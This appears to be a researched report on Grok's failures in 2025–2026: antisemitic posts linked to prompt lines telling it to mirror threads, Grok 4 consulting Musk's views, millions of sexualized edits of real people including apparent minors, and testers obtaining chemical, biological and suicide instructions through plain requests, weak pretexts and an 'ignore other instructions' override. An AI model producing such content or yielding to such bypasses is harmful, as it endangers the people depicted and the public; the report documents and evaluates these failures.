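None of these instructions mentions Jews or Hitler. xAI said they led Grok to set aside its "core values" in order to be engaging, and to reinforce whatever was already in a thread, including hate speech. This is plausible, because earlier messages in a conversation can influence a model's replies, as may have happened with Good Rudi, and here the instructions also told Grok to match the tone. Musk had similarly called Grok "too compliant to user prompts" on 9 July.

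The timing supports xAI's account. The published lines had been in place for about 31 hours when the code update went live. The posts that caused the outrage came after the update and stopped when xAI withdrew it. Later events also suggest that the "politically incorrect" permission was not enough on its own to cause the posts. Grok 4 launched with a version of it, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*, and nothing on the scale of 8 July seems to have followed.

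Deleting the published line did not show whether that line caused the offensive posts, because xAI made several other changes within about a day. It also withdrew the old instructions, paused the bot, announced a block on hate speech and released a new model, and any of these might have stopped the posts. The ablations could separate the effects, but xAI published only its conclusions, without the test conversations or the number of antisemitic replies with and without each line.

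The idea that Grok was copying its users only partly explains the posts. The person who asked who could "deal with this problem" strongly implied the answer, and a bot told to reflect the thread would go along with it. The remark about surnames is harder to explain this way. As Czopek describes it, the troll's post was cruel about dead children but not antisemitic, so Grok was copying a user only if someone else had already brought up the surname.

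### How much depended on the model

xAI said that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", in the wording that The Hill's *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy* quotes. Yet on 12 July, Musk wrote that he had spent several hours on the system prompt and that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*.

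Both statements can be true if the company was describing what triggered the posts and Musk was describing why the trigger worked. The three lines contain no antisemitic ideas. They make some replies more likely than others, but training determines which replies the model can produce and how firmly it avoids the worst of them. Given the same lines, a model trained to drop any tone that leads to praising genocide might have produced nothing worse than rude jokes.

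Some observers thought the prompt could not fully explain the posts. In *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?*, the newsletter writer Max Read argued that editing a prompt is generally not enough to change a chatbot's personality so completely. He thought new training data had probably contributed, and mentioned speculation that xAI had trained Grok on the replies to Musk's request for "divisive facts". One tester, Wyatt Walls, suspected that xAI had quietly put Grok 4 on X before its launch, because the bot had answered a question about Jeffrey Epstein as if it were Musk. Nobody has confirmed either theory. The fact that the posts stopped doesn't rule out either one, because a company can restore an old model as easily as an old prompt.

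Researchers could determine how much the model itself contributed to the offensive posts by giving the threads of 8 July to Grok, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, with and without the three lines of instructions, and counting the antisemitic replies. This experiment would be easy to run. Nobody appears to have published one, though several tests are similar.

The New York Times asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, using system prompts that xAI had published on different dates. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes the results. With the 16 May prompt, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, but with the July prompt it said the left. By 11 July, the answers had moved right on more than half the questions, particularly those on government and the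 economy. About a third, mostly on social issues, had moved left, according to a Times passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). A business version of Grok without xAI's editorial instructions answered more neutrally, much as ChatGPT and Gemini did.

This is good evidence that xAI's prompts shift Grok's politics, but imprecisely, since xAI presumably wasn't trying to move a third of the answers left. It is weaker evidence about the Hitler posts, because Grok was answering survey questions rather than replying in hostile threads, and the published prompts didn't contain the main line that xAI blamed.

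A CNN correspondent, Hadas Gold, compared different models by asking paid versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok to be antisemitic. She got Grok to adopt a "white nationalist tone", though only after some trying, as Mediaite's *CNN Correspondent Directs Grok AI to Adopt ‘White Nationalist Tone’ During Experiment* reported. Her request was explicit, whereas xAI's three lines asked for nothing antisemitic, so her result doesn't show how another model would have handled them. (Later comparisons score several models on antisemitic prompts.)

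### How often Grok turned abusive

The screenshots from July can't show how often Grok behaved like this, because people shared the worst ones. The blogger thezvi admitted in *No, Grok, No* that his examples were cherry-picked and "somewhat engineered", and argued that this was the right standard. It is a fair standard for deciding whether a public bot can produce such a post, but not for estimating how often it does.

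In *@GrokSet*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected about 1.1 million posts from conversations involving Grok on X between March and early October 2025. They ran Grok's replies through Detoxify, a program that scores text for abuse. It flagged 366 replies, or 0.09%, mostly for obscenity and casual insults. Three annotators read the flagged replies and found that Grok had often written them because users had asked it to play a character or because it had copied their tone. In one case, a user swore at Grok, and it gave a correct but profane explanation of why a dead animal's feet twitch in boiling water.

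The second cause supports xAI's explanation, since Grok evidently also copied its users' tone outside those 16 hours. The 0.09% rate is low, but at the volume Mei and colleagues measured in August, it would mean roughly 4,000 flagged replies a week, although many would contain nothing worse than swearing.

Detoxify also flagged no threats or attacks on people's identity in a period that included 8 July, which can't be true of all Grok's posts. Migliarini and colleagues note that X may have removed the worst posts before they collected their data, and call their figure a conservative lower bound. Detoxify may also miss hatred expressed without obscenities. Grok's answer about Hitler contained none, and a program trained on abusive comments could plausibly score it as mild.

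### Grok 4 and Musk's opinions

Users noticed a different problem with Grok 4 the day after its release. Willison asked it for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Grok's displayed reasoning included a search of X for Musk's posts on the subject, on the grounds that his stance "could provide context, given his influence". It then answered "Israel".

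Grok didn't always search for Musk's views. *New Grok AI model surprises experts by checking Elon Musk’s views* reports that two other people saw it do so, but for another user it looked up its own earlier statements and chose "Palestine". It searched for Musk's views on American immigration policy, but not when asked for the best type of mango.

Grok 4's published prompt contained no instruction to consult Musk. For controversial questions, it called for sources representing "all parties and stakeholders", and Read suggests that the model may have counted Musk among the stakeholders. On 15 July, xAI explained that the model reasoned that it had no opinion as an AI but that xAI had made it, so it looked for what the company or Musk had said (quoted in Willison, 2025). If that is accurate, the deference emerged from the model's training, its search tool and a question about its own views,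 not from an order by xAI. An outsider would have struggled to predict it from the prompt, and people found it only because Grok displayed its searches.

xAI's fix was another instruction, telling Grok that its responses must come from "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. The company also dealt with a leftover from the week before. Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web, found the jokes about "MechaHitler" and gave that as its name. xAI told it not to trust outside sources about its own identity, and later added "even when asked". A bot that posts in public and then searches the web can pick up its predecessor's mistakes without any retraining.

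### What the published prompts show

The public repository let outsiders date the July edits to the minute, see which line xAI had deleted and rerun old versions. *Don't Change My View* (2025), a paper on detecting ideological bias from a model's answers, also used the repository. The paper compares Grok 4's published prompt with a copy rewritten to favour a conservative Christian worldview. The results suggest that the method works on long, realistic prompts as well as short artificial ones, although this part of the study used only one pair of prompts.

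Outsiders can't check that the prompt xAI publishes is the one Grok uses. Willison found no trace in the repository's history of the line about not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct, so someone who read every published version in July would have studied the wrong instructions. xAI updated the repository by hand, and Willison recommended updating it automatically whenever the company deployed a new prompt.

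Asking Grok for its prompt is not a reliable way to learn what the prompt says. One user reported that Grok 4 Heavy, the most expensive version, refused to show its prompt, though Willison later added that this might have been a display bug. Even an accurate, current prompt would not include the training data, the filters or the code that assembles the instructions. xAI said the July fault began in that code.

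In May 2025, The Verge listed xAI and Anthropic among the very few major AI companies that had made their system prompts public. In 2026, Willison described Anthropic as the only major lab that publishes its consumer chatbots' prompts. xAI's GitHub page still listed its prompt repository that September, but the last update was on 18 November 2025, months before the company released Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6.

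## Sexualized images of real people

Around New Year 2026, people used the @grok account, whose text posts xAI had apologised for in July 2025, to digitally undress strangers in photographs, often in a reply under the stranger's own post. xAI's rules had banned pornographic likenesses of people since January 2025, but this did little to stop Grok from making sexualized pictures on request and posting them in public.

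### From drawing celebrities to editing photographs

Grok first made images in August 2024, when xAI released Grok-2 and connected it to FLUX.1, an image model from the German start-up Black Forest Labs. xAI put few limits on what users could request. Reporters at The Verge got a suggestive picture of Taylor Swift and one of Donald Trump in a Nazi uniform, although Grok refused to draw a naked woman. OpenAI's image generator at the time refused requests to depict named public figures.

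That December, xAI introduced its own image model, Aurora, which works more like a chatbot. It breaks pictures into small units and predicts each one from the text and image units before it. Those earlier units can come from a user's photograph, so a model of this kind can alter existing pictures as well as create new ones. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, a newsletter article from DeepLearning.AI, names Aurora as the model that generated the images of January 2026.

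In August 2025 xAI released Grok Imagine, a tool that turns pictures into short videos and has a setting called "spicy". Jess Weatherbed of The Verge asked it for Taylor Swift celebrating at a music festival and then chose that setting. The video showed Swift topless, although Weatherbed hadn't asked for nudity.

In May 2025, 404 Media reported that X users were tagging Grok in replies to women's photographs and asking it to remove their clothes, and that Grok was responding with pictures of the women in underwear or bikinis. A new feature for altering photographs on X followed months later, on 29 December, according to The Independent. Two days after that, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini.

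New York Times reporters Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, used data from an analytics company to count the images Grok posted. It posted 311,762 in the nine days before Musk's picture and more than 4.4 million in the nine days that began with it, about 14 times as many. The new feature and Musk's post came too close together to tell how much each contributed to the increase.

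### Counting the images

At least four teams tried to measure how much of this output was sexual. Bloomberg published a count by the researcher Genevieve Oh, who followed the @grok account for 24 hours in early January. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit that studies online abuse, estimated a total from a random sample. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) reports a count that began before the peak, done for the European non-profit AI Forensics.

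| Count | Period | Images examined | What qualified | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oh, for Bloomberg | 24 hours in early January | Grok's posts on X | Sexually suggestive or undressing | About 6,700 an hour |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | Sexualized images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000 | Sexualized images of men, women or children | 65%, or 3.0 million |
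| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 | People in minimal attire | 53% |

Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* gives Oh's figure as 6,700 images in a 24-hour period, while Bloomberg gave it as 6,700 an hour. The other counts suggest Bloomberg's version is right. The Times estimate works out to about 8,300 images an hour and the CCDH's to about 11,400, whereas 6,700 a day would be about 280 an hour.

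The Times used one AI model to find images containing women and another to judge whether those images were sexual. Its reporters then checked a selection by hand. They called their 41% figure conservative, and it leaves out men. The CCDH included men and children and defined "sexualized" broadly, so its higher share is unsurprising.

Two smaller figures are harder to reconcile with the others. Copyleaks, a company that sells AI detection software, found roughly one nonconsensual sexualized image a minute on 31 December, but only in the stream of images it was watching. Firstpost reported an analysis by Peryton Intelligence, a digital forensics firm, in which requests to the feature peaked at nearly 200,000 on 2 January. That can hardly include every image request, because Grok posted almost half a million images a day on average that week. Peryton may have counted only one type of request.

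The CCDH is not a neutral party, because Musk sued it in 2023 over its research on hate speech on X. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January 2026. But the Times used different data and classifiers and also found well over a million images, so the evidence for the scale doesn't rest on the CCDH alone.

### How 101 images became 23,000

The CCDH drew its 20,000 images at random from about 4.6 million that Grok had posted. According to Red Hot Cyber, it used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to judge whether each one was photorealistic, whether it was sexualized and how old the person looked. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the CCDH classed 12,995 of the sampled images, just under 65%, as sexualized. From this, the CCDH estimated that Grok had posted 3,002,712 sexualized images in total.

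Each image in the sample represented about 231 images on X. The CCDH found 101 sexualized images in the sample that appeared to show children, which gave its estimate of 23,338 on X. One more such image in the sample would have raised the estimate by about 231, so the last few digits are meaningless.

Sampling error alone has little effect on the larger estimate. Another random sample of the same size would probably have put it between 2.97 and 3.03 million. For images of children, the same calculation gives a wide range, roughly 19,000 to 28,000, but even the low end is a very large number.

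Judging age is a bigger problem, because neither people nor models can reliably tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old in a picture, especially one that an image generator has altered. In South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*, a CCDH spokesperson said the sample was "manually reviewed", which should have removed the obvious mistakes. If 30 of the 101 were young adults, the estimate would fall to about 16,000. It would rise if the classifier had missed images of children that nobody then reviewed.

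Bouchaud's sample of 20,000 images provides a partial check on the CCDH's figure. He used Google's Gemini model to identify images of people who looked 18 or younger, which made up 2% of the sample, or about 400. He reviewed these by hand and found 30 that showed girls or young women, some of them very young, in minimal attire. That is 0.15% of his sample, compared with 0.5% of the CCDH's. At his rate, 4.6 million images would include about 7,000 of this kind.

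The two results don't contradict each other, because most of Bouchaud's week came before the surge, he looked only at clothing, and he warned against generalising beyond his data. But they suggest that a range from several thousand to almost thirty thousand is a fairer description than 23,338. The CCDH also counted cartoon images of children separately and estimated about 9,900, which corresponds to only about 43 in the sample.

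People have stated the estimate with more certainty as they have repeated it. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, the legal scholar Vergnolle (2026) writes that users generated "at least 23,000" images of child sexual abuse material. The CCDH's figure was a central estimate, not a minimum. Its category was also broader than the legal one because it included children in swimwear. Whether a given image is illegal depends on the country and the picture.

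Some of the material was probably worse than anything in these samples. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks child sexual abuse online, saw users of a dark web forum sharing topless pictures of girls and crediting Grok with making them. The charity's *Dark web users cite Grok as tool for making 'criminal imagery'* (2026) describes the pictures as criminal. The link to Grok comes from the forum's users, who could be wrong or lying, though they had no obvious reason to name the wrong tool.

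### What "sexualized" meant

The CCDH counted an image as sexualized if it showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. An ordinary picture of an adult in a bikini at the beach would count, and so would Musk's picture of himself. According to an AFP report carried by SpaceDaily, the CCDH did not say how many of the images lacked consent, so its figure of three million should not be read as a count of nonconsensual deepfakes.

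The bikini pictures can still be harmful, even if they would pass for holiday snaps. A woman who posts a photograph of herself in a coat has not agreed to appear nearly naked. It is wrong to make such an image without her consent, but a classifier given only the finished picture can't detect whether she consented. To measure consent, researchers would need the original photograph, the request and the requester's identity.

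Bouchaud gathered 50,000 posts that mentioned @grok, of which at least a quarter asked for an image. About 95% of the mentions were replies to other posts, and in 97.5% of those replies the person tagging Grok had not written the original post. These shares include people asking Grok ordinary questions, so they don't give the rate for undressing requests.

In several cases, teenagers posted pictures of themselves and asked Grok for something innocent, such as depicting them as a ballerina. Men then replied asking Grok to show the teenagers in a bikini, fishnet clothing or an explicit sexual pose, and Grok complied each time. Gemini recognised public figures in only 6% of the images in Bouchaud's collection, so most of the people depicted were probably private individuals or minor influencers.

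This was worse than the same edit on a private site because the picture appeared as a public reply, where the person in it and her followers could see it. Conger and colleagues compare X with Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people, which hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Grok was posting more sexualized images than that in an average day, though videos take more work than still pictures, so the comparison somewhat understates the forum's activity.

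### The restrictions and the tests that followed

X limited image generation by @grok to paying users on the night of 8 to 9 January, which greatly reduced the number of images. Anyone willing to pay could still use it to undress a stranger in an image, although leaving a billing record with X might have deterred some people.

The second restriction followed on 14 January in the United States (15 January in Europe). X said it would no longer let anyone, including paying users, use the @grok account to make images of "real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis".

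Grok's behaviour seems to have changed shortly before that announcement. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the share it was tracking on X had fallen from around half to below 10% by 13 and 14 January. The paywall could have caused part of this drop if paying users asked for different things, but a change of customers probably wouldn't explain such a large fall. AI Forensics took it as a sign that some safeguards were now in place.

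The restrictions largely worked on X. Conger and colleagues found that Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis afterwards, though it would still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Rules based on a garment typically have this weakness, because a user who wants to humiliate someone can choose a different garment. A complete rule has to cover the purpose of the edit.

On the app and website, AI Forensics found that Grok would produce images far more explicit than those on X, including full nudity and sexual acts. On 19 January it was still finding Grok Imagine output that depicted people it suspected were minors, and it reported that output to the French authorities. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* described the app as still undressing real people after the restriction on X.

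The Reuters test was the most informative because it recorded Grok's failures as a share of attempts. Reporters gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and one another, told it that the people had not consented, and asked for sexualized versions. Grok produced them for 45 of 55 prompts in mid-January and for 29 of 43 in a second batch at the end of the month. With so few prompts, the decline from 82% to 67% could be due to chance. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or very similar requests.

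A model usually can't tell whether someone has consented, but in these requests the reporters told Grok that the person had not, which should have led it to refuse. CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*, a Reuters story, still cited the finding in October 2026, but the tests don't cover the models xAI has released since they were run.

X was also slow to remove old images. Of the 101 images of children in the CCDH's sample, 29% were still on X on 15 January. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* covered a report that sexualized images of celebrities remained available. Grok's competitors were better at refusing requests, but they weren't perfect. The same coverage found that Google's Gemini rejected one request but eventually made a picture of a celebrity trapped in a giant's hand.

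### Lapses, hackers and users

The first explanation came from the chatbot's own account, @grok, which posted, "We've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them" (Fatimah, 2026, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*). A chatbot's explanation of its own failures is weak evidence, but X in effect admitted that the safeguards needed fixing when it later introduced restrictions.

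X put the responsibility on users, saying that people who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). In mid-January, Musk wrote that he knew of no naked images of minors that Grok had made. He said that Grok refused to produce anything illegal and that "adversarial hacking" of its prompts might sometimes cause something unexpected, which the company would fix.

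The users deserve blame, and the law in many countries holds them responsible. But xAI's model made the picture from a user's sentence and published it from the company's own account, whereas in the upload comparison the user supplies the finished picture.

Hacking is an even worse explanation, because "Put her in a tiny black bikini" is a plain request and Grok complied with it. The company also had ample warning, since 404 Media had described the practice seven months earlier and The Verge had reported the topless video of Swift in August. xAI has reported that its text models comply with 0% of requests for child sexual abuse material, but that figure covers written replies, not edited photographs.

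xAI could make a better defence, which is that the line is difficult to draw. Swimwear is legal, shops sell it with pictures of models, and people may want to edit their own holiday photographs. A filter on the wording of requests would miss insults phrased innocently and block some harmless edits.

This is less persuasive because X had the information to do better. X knows which account posted a photograph and which account is asking to change it, so it could have let people alter only pictures they had posted themselves, at least where the edit removed clothing. A determined person could still have saved a stranger's photograph and uploaded it again, but the rule would have stopped the easiest form of the abuse, a one-line reply under someone else's post. A second classifier could also have checked the finished image before Grok posted it. The drop to below 10% within two weeks suggests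 that xAI could act quickly once it chose to.

Staffing may help explain why xAI hadn't acted earlier. Vergnolle cites a Washington Post report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. She argues that xAI removed the guardrails, or never built them, for speed, edginess and market value. The first two motives match xAI's own marketing, but the third is harder to prove. X's head of product announced record engagement on 6 January without mentioning the images, and Le Monde reported in March that French prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value.

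### Where the official actions stand

As of early December 2026, neither of the two main European investigations had produced a decision.

Ofcom, Britain's media and online safety regulator, began investigating X on 12 January. It is examining whether X assessed the risk of illegal content, prevented users from seeing it and removed it quickly. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). Musk responded that Britain wanted "any excuse for censorship", according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*.

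On 14 October, Ofcom said that it had gathered its evidence and would now decide whether X had broken the law. If it finds reasonable grounds to believe so, it must send X a provisional view and let the company respond before making a final decision. Ofcom can't investigate how people made images in the separate Grok app, because the Online Safety Act doesn't fully cover chatbots.

Ofcom has nevertheless negotiated changes there. In January the company blocked the standalone service from making or displaying images of real people in revealing clothes. It has since stopped people with British IP addresses from viewing or generating pornographic images in Grok, and barred companions such as Ani from sexually explicit conversation with British users. X also fixed a fault that had let accounts see pornography without completing an age check. These are the most concrete results of any official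 action so far, though Ofcom announced them without publishing tests of how well the limits work.

The European Commission opened its investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law for large online platforms. Its central question, quoted in Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026), is whether X assessed and reduced the risks of Grok's features and sent the Commission a risk report before deploying them. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. In one, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle still treated the investigation as open on 3 December. The Commission's €120 million fine against X in December 2025 was for other breaches, and inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien* lists no later fine.

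A new EU ban on "nudifier" systems, AI tools that make sexually explicit images of identifiable people without their consent, also took effect that same week. Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect* reports that the Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta how they were protecting users from such tools. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule when it had yet to enforce the existing ones. But the ban applies to the maker of the tool, whereas the Digital Services Act case concerns X's duties as a platform.

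California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation on 14 January and sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter two days later. It is unclear whether this has led to anything further. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in January over explicit deepfakes of herself. Plaintiffs in other lawsuits allege that the company left out standard safeguards and trained Grok on child sexual abuse material. There is no sign yet of a ruling on whether these allegations are true.

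Indonesia and Malaysia acted most quickly, blocking Grok in January. Both restored access within weeks, after the company promised stronger safeguards. In France, prosecutors widened an existing criminal investigation of X to include the deepfakes and searched the company's Paris offices in February.

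## Plain requests for weapons and other dangerous instructions

Grok answers questions about weapons in private chats, where only xAI can see how many people ask and how often Grok complies. Most of the early evidence therefore comes from individuals who asked for something dangerous and published an account of the reply. By contrast, outsiders could collect and count the images in which Grok undressed people, because it posted them in public replies.

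### Grok 3 in February 2025

About a week after xAI released Grok 3, Linus Ekenstam, a software entrepreneur and self-described "AI evangelist", wrote that it was giving him "hundreds of pages of detailed instructions" for making chemical weapons, with a full list of suppliers (Daily Dot, 2025). He also asked for plans to assassinate Musk and received several. He said that he and about nine other people had been trying to reach xAI to ask it to remove some of the material or switch Grok off for a while.

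Other users reported similar answers. One published a conversation that moved from drug dealing to making drugs and then nerve gas, and ended with a chemical weapon that Grok had apparently invented and named. All such reports call for caution because a language model can describe an imaginary weapon as confidently as a real one, and few people posting screenshots could have told the difference.

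Ekenstam later wrote that xAI had added safeguards. According to VentureBeat, he said the "triggers now seem to be working", although it was still possible to get around some of them. His word "triggers" suggests that xAI added an input filter rather than retraining the model. The safeguards he noticed came after customers had complained.

### Grok 4 in July 2025

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. A safety tester who uses the name Eleventh Hour tried it over the next two days and described the results on a forum for discussing AI safety. The tester had no objection to a chatbot that writes pornography or politically incorrect opinions, and was looking for more serious failures.

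Eleventh Hour asked Grok about two nerve agents, fentanyl, plague bacteria, nuclear weapons, extremist propaganda and, indirectly, suicide. Grok reportedly answered all seven requests in detail. Its reply about one nerve agent ran to several pages. The propaganda was in Arabic and called for attacks on civilians.

The tester used no role play and did not build up to the requests gradually. The most elaborate techniques were a flimsy claim of a harmless purpose and an instruction to ignore other instructions. The instruction is arguably a very weak jailbreak, so not every request was completely plain. But an ordinary user could soon get past a safeguard that fails against either technique.

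Some of the seven answers were more dangerous than others. Eleventh Hour considered the nuclear one the least serious because hardly anyone can obtain the material. The suicide answer probably had the most direct potential for harm. Grok interpreted a vague request as a question about methods and gave step-by-step instructions, when the person asking might have been in crisis. The tester also thought nothing would stop Grok 4 from helping with advanced biological weapons, but this was a guess. The tests did not cover those weapons, malicious code or child safety.

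On 15 July, Eleventh Hour added that simple keyword filters had begun to block some questions about chemical weapons, biological weapons and self-harm. The filters stopped none of the methods in the original report. The next day, after talking to a member of xAI's safety staff, the tester saw no further changes.

Keyword filters are easy to get around because a user can describe a chemical without naming it. Filters can also block harmless text. Eleventh Hour's report complained about dangerous instructions Grok had written but didn't include them. The forum uses language models to screen first-time posts for spam, and OpenAI's interface rejected the report as a possible violation of its usage policy.

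### Naming the danger and answering anyway

Grok 4 is a reasoning model, which means it generates intermediate text before its reply, and the app displays a summary of this text. When Eleventh Hour asked about a nerve agent, the summary described the request as dangerous and illegal, but Grok then researched the subject and supplied the instructions. It also described a guide to nuclear weapons as dangerous before providing one.

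The tester concluded that Grok could identify a harmful request but failed to refuse it. This fits how developers build chatbots, because a model can learn from its pre-training text that nerve agents are deadly and banned, but it needs refusal training to decline to explain them. Grok 4 behaved like a model that had received little refusal training.

Another possible explanation is that Grok was following badly written instructions. Jonathan Hall, who reviews Britain's terrorism laws for the government, said in January 2026 that Grok was told to refuse when a user showed "clear intent" to build a weapon, whereas Anthropic's Claude was told to withhold information that could be used to make one (LBC, *Top terror expert warns 'we can't underestimate' impact of AI on terrorism*). Under Grok's rule, a model could classify a subject as dangerous and still answer if the user had stated no intent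 to build anything. Hall was speaking six months after the Grok 4 tests, so the rule may have been different in July.

The displayed reasoning is imperfect evidence for either explanation because it is a summary, and because the text a model generates before an answer may not show what caused the answer. In the plague test, the reasoning was almost entirely unrelated to the question and included a search of X for xAI's announcements.

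Still, a model that can already identify dangerous requests should be easier to fix than one that can't. Engineers would mainly need to train it to decline the requests it identifies, or have a second program check its reasoning before the user sees a reply.

### The LBC test in January 2026

The British radio station LBC got similar results half a year later. Henrys reported in *Grok instructs users how to make chemical weapons* that Grok explained how to make a toxin and two poison gases and gave information on producing a biological weapon, all in less than five minutes.

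This time Grok said that biosecurity rules restricted certain details and tried to steer the conversation towards safer topics, but LBC found these safeguards "surprisingly easy" to bypass. The station did not say which version of Grok it used. It also, sensibly, did not explain how it bypassed the safeguards, so it is unclear whether the reporters repeated a plain request or used a mild jailbreak.

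LBC also tried three competitors. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot gave no details that would help someone make a chemical weapon, and Claude ended the conversation.

The British government called the findings "deeply concerning" and raised them with xAI. The company did not comment before publication, but LBC received an automated email that read "Legacy Media Lies".

Lennie Phillips, a researcher at the defence think tank RUSI, said that Grok's information "widens the pool of potential users of chemical agents", as quoted in RUSI's *Grok instructs users how to make chemical weapons*. He had investigated the use of chemical weapons in Syria for the international body that enforces the ban on them. He thought the information would encourage people who had assumed they needed special facilities, and noted that it also covered the mistakes that get people caught. James Milnes, a former NATO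 weapons specialist, was less worried. He told LBC that most of the knowledge had been public for years and that the main constraints were still intent, materials and practical competence.

Phillips and Milnes could both be right, because Phillips was mostly describing how many people might try to make a weapon and avoid detection, while Milnes was describing what it takes to succeed.

### What individual testers can establish

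| Test | Model | Approach | Rivals tried | Expert views on the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ekenstam, February 2025 | Grok 3 | Few details published | None reported | None reported |
| Eleventh Hour, July 2025 | Grok 4 | Plain requests and weak pretexts | None reported | None reported |
| LBC, January 2026 | Not stated | Bypassed Grok's first objections | ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude | Several weapons specialists |

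There is little reason to doubt that the behaviour occurred. Three separate testers reported it over 11 months, none described needing much effort to produce it, and new filters appeared after the first two complaints.

Eleventh Hour's seven requests don't show how often Grok 4 complied with dangerous questions, because the tester chose the requests and did not report the number of attempts. The tester later commented that one of the prompts had been worded to be short and to work on the first turn, so there was at least some selection. If the requests had been a random sample of dangerous questions, each asked once, seven detailed answers would imply, with 95% confidence, that Grok 4 complied with at least 65% of such questions.

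Nobody published a technical check of the Grok 3 or Grok 4 answers. Eleventh Hour tested only whether Grok would comply, not whether the instructions worked. Specialists told LBC that Grok's guidance on the toxin could cause serious harm, including by accidentally poisoning the person who followed it. This means the answer was dangerous, but not necessarily correct.

Errors can be hard to spot in a long, fluent answer. GNET, a research network that studies extremism and technology, describes a chatbot's reply of several thousand words that resembled a protocol for producing a virus. Experts found technical inaccuracies in it. The example is not specific to Grok, but it shows that a reply's length is poor evidence of its usefulness.

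Only LBC tried other chatbots, and it did not report how many attempts each one got.

### Hedged compliance in other models

In a 2026 pilot study, Tech Against Terrorism, a London-based non-profit that works against terrorist activity online, graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models. The testers asked one question at a time in English, with no jailbreak and no second attempt after a refusal. Some requests stated a harmful purpose, some gave no purpose, and others claimed to be for research.

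The models refused fully in 57% of cases, according to Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026). The next largest category, at 15% or roughly 370 responses, was hedged compliance, in which a model refused or gave a warning but then provided the content. The National's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026) reported that the organisation considered the refusal in these answers purely cosmetic.

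Naming the danger and then complying, as Grok 4 did, was therefore fairly common in other companies' models a year later. This pattern also makes refusals harder to measure. A scorer who checked only the first sentence of each response would have counted the hedged answers as refusals and reported a refusal rate of 72%. Some of Grok's warnings, however, appeared in the displayed reasoning, so a scorer who saw only the final reply could miss them and record straightforward compliance.

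Around a third of all responses gave help that the organisation considered usable and beyond what a web search would easily find. This average includes two models whose safety training other people had removed, a process called abliteration. They complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If every model received about the same number of questions, leaving out these two would lower the average to roughly 27%, which is still high for such simple questions but better represents ordinary models.

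Refusal rates also varied widely by subject. The models refused about 80% of questions about explosives, but only about a third of those about knives, improvised chemical weapons and acquiring firearms. They complied with about two-thirds of requests in a group that included operational security (ways to avoid being caught). Phillips had been particularly concerned about Grok giving this kind of advice, but on this evidence many other models would probably have given some of it too.

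Compliance also depended on the stated purpose, rising from 17% when the user declared a harmful aim to 42% when the user made the same request but claimed to be doing research. This is a dilemma for developers, because researchers do ask about weapons and a chatbot can't verify who is a researcher. A rule that depends on clear intent, like the one Hall attributed to Grok, is especially vulnerable, since a dangerous user only has to avoid mentioning the plan.

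Tech Against Terrorism calls its results a conservative floor. That description is fair for persistent users, who would rephrase a question after a refusal. It is less certain for terrorist misuse as a whole, because the pilot covered only 26 of about 150 types of request and models might do better or worse on the rest.

### Grok's place in the benchmark

The pilot doesn't provide a score for Grok. Published descriptions of it name models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and several other developers, but not xAI. These lists are incomplete, so Grok may still have been tested. Claude and Falcon3, a model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest. Mistral's two models ranked last, apart from the two abliterated models.

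The second edition, which Tech Against Terrorism released in October 2026, included Grok. Enter.co's *IA y terrorismo*, relaying a WIRED report, describes an answer in which Grok gave a complete plan for using anonymous accounts to spread a hostile story about an "enemy" group. The answer resembles the propaganda that Eleventh Hour had obtained from Grok 4 more than a year earlier. The article uses Grok's answer as an example of models that refuse to discuss mass-casualty attacks but fail on radicalisation. It gives no score or version number for Grok, and xAI did not respond to WIRED's request for comment.

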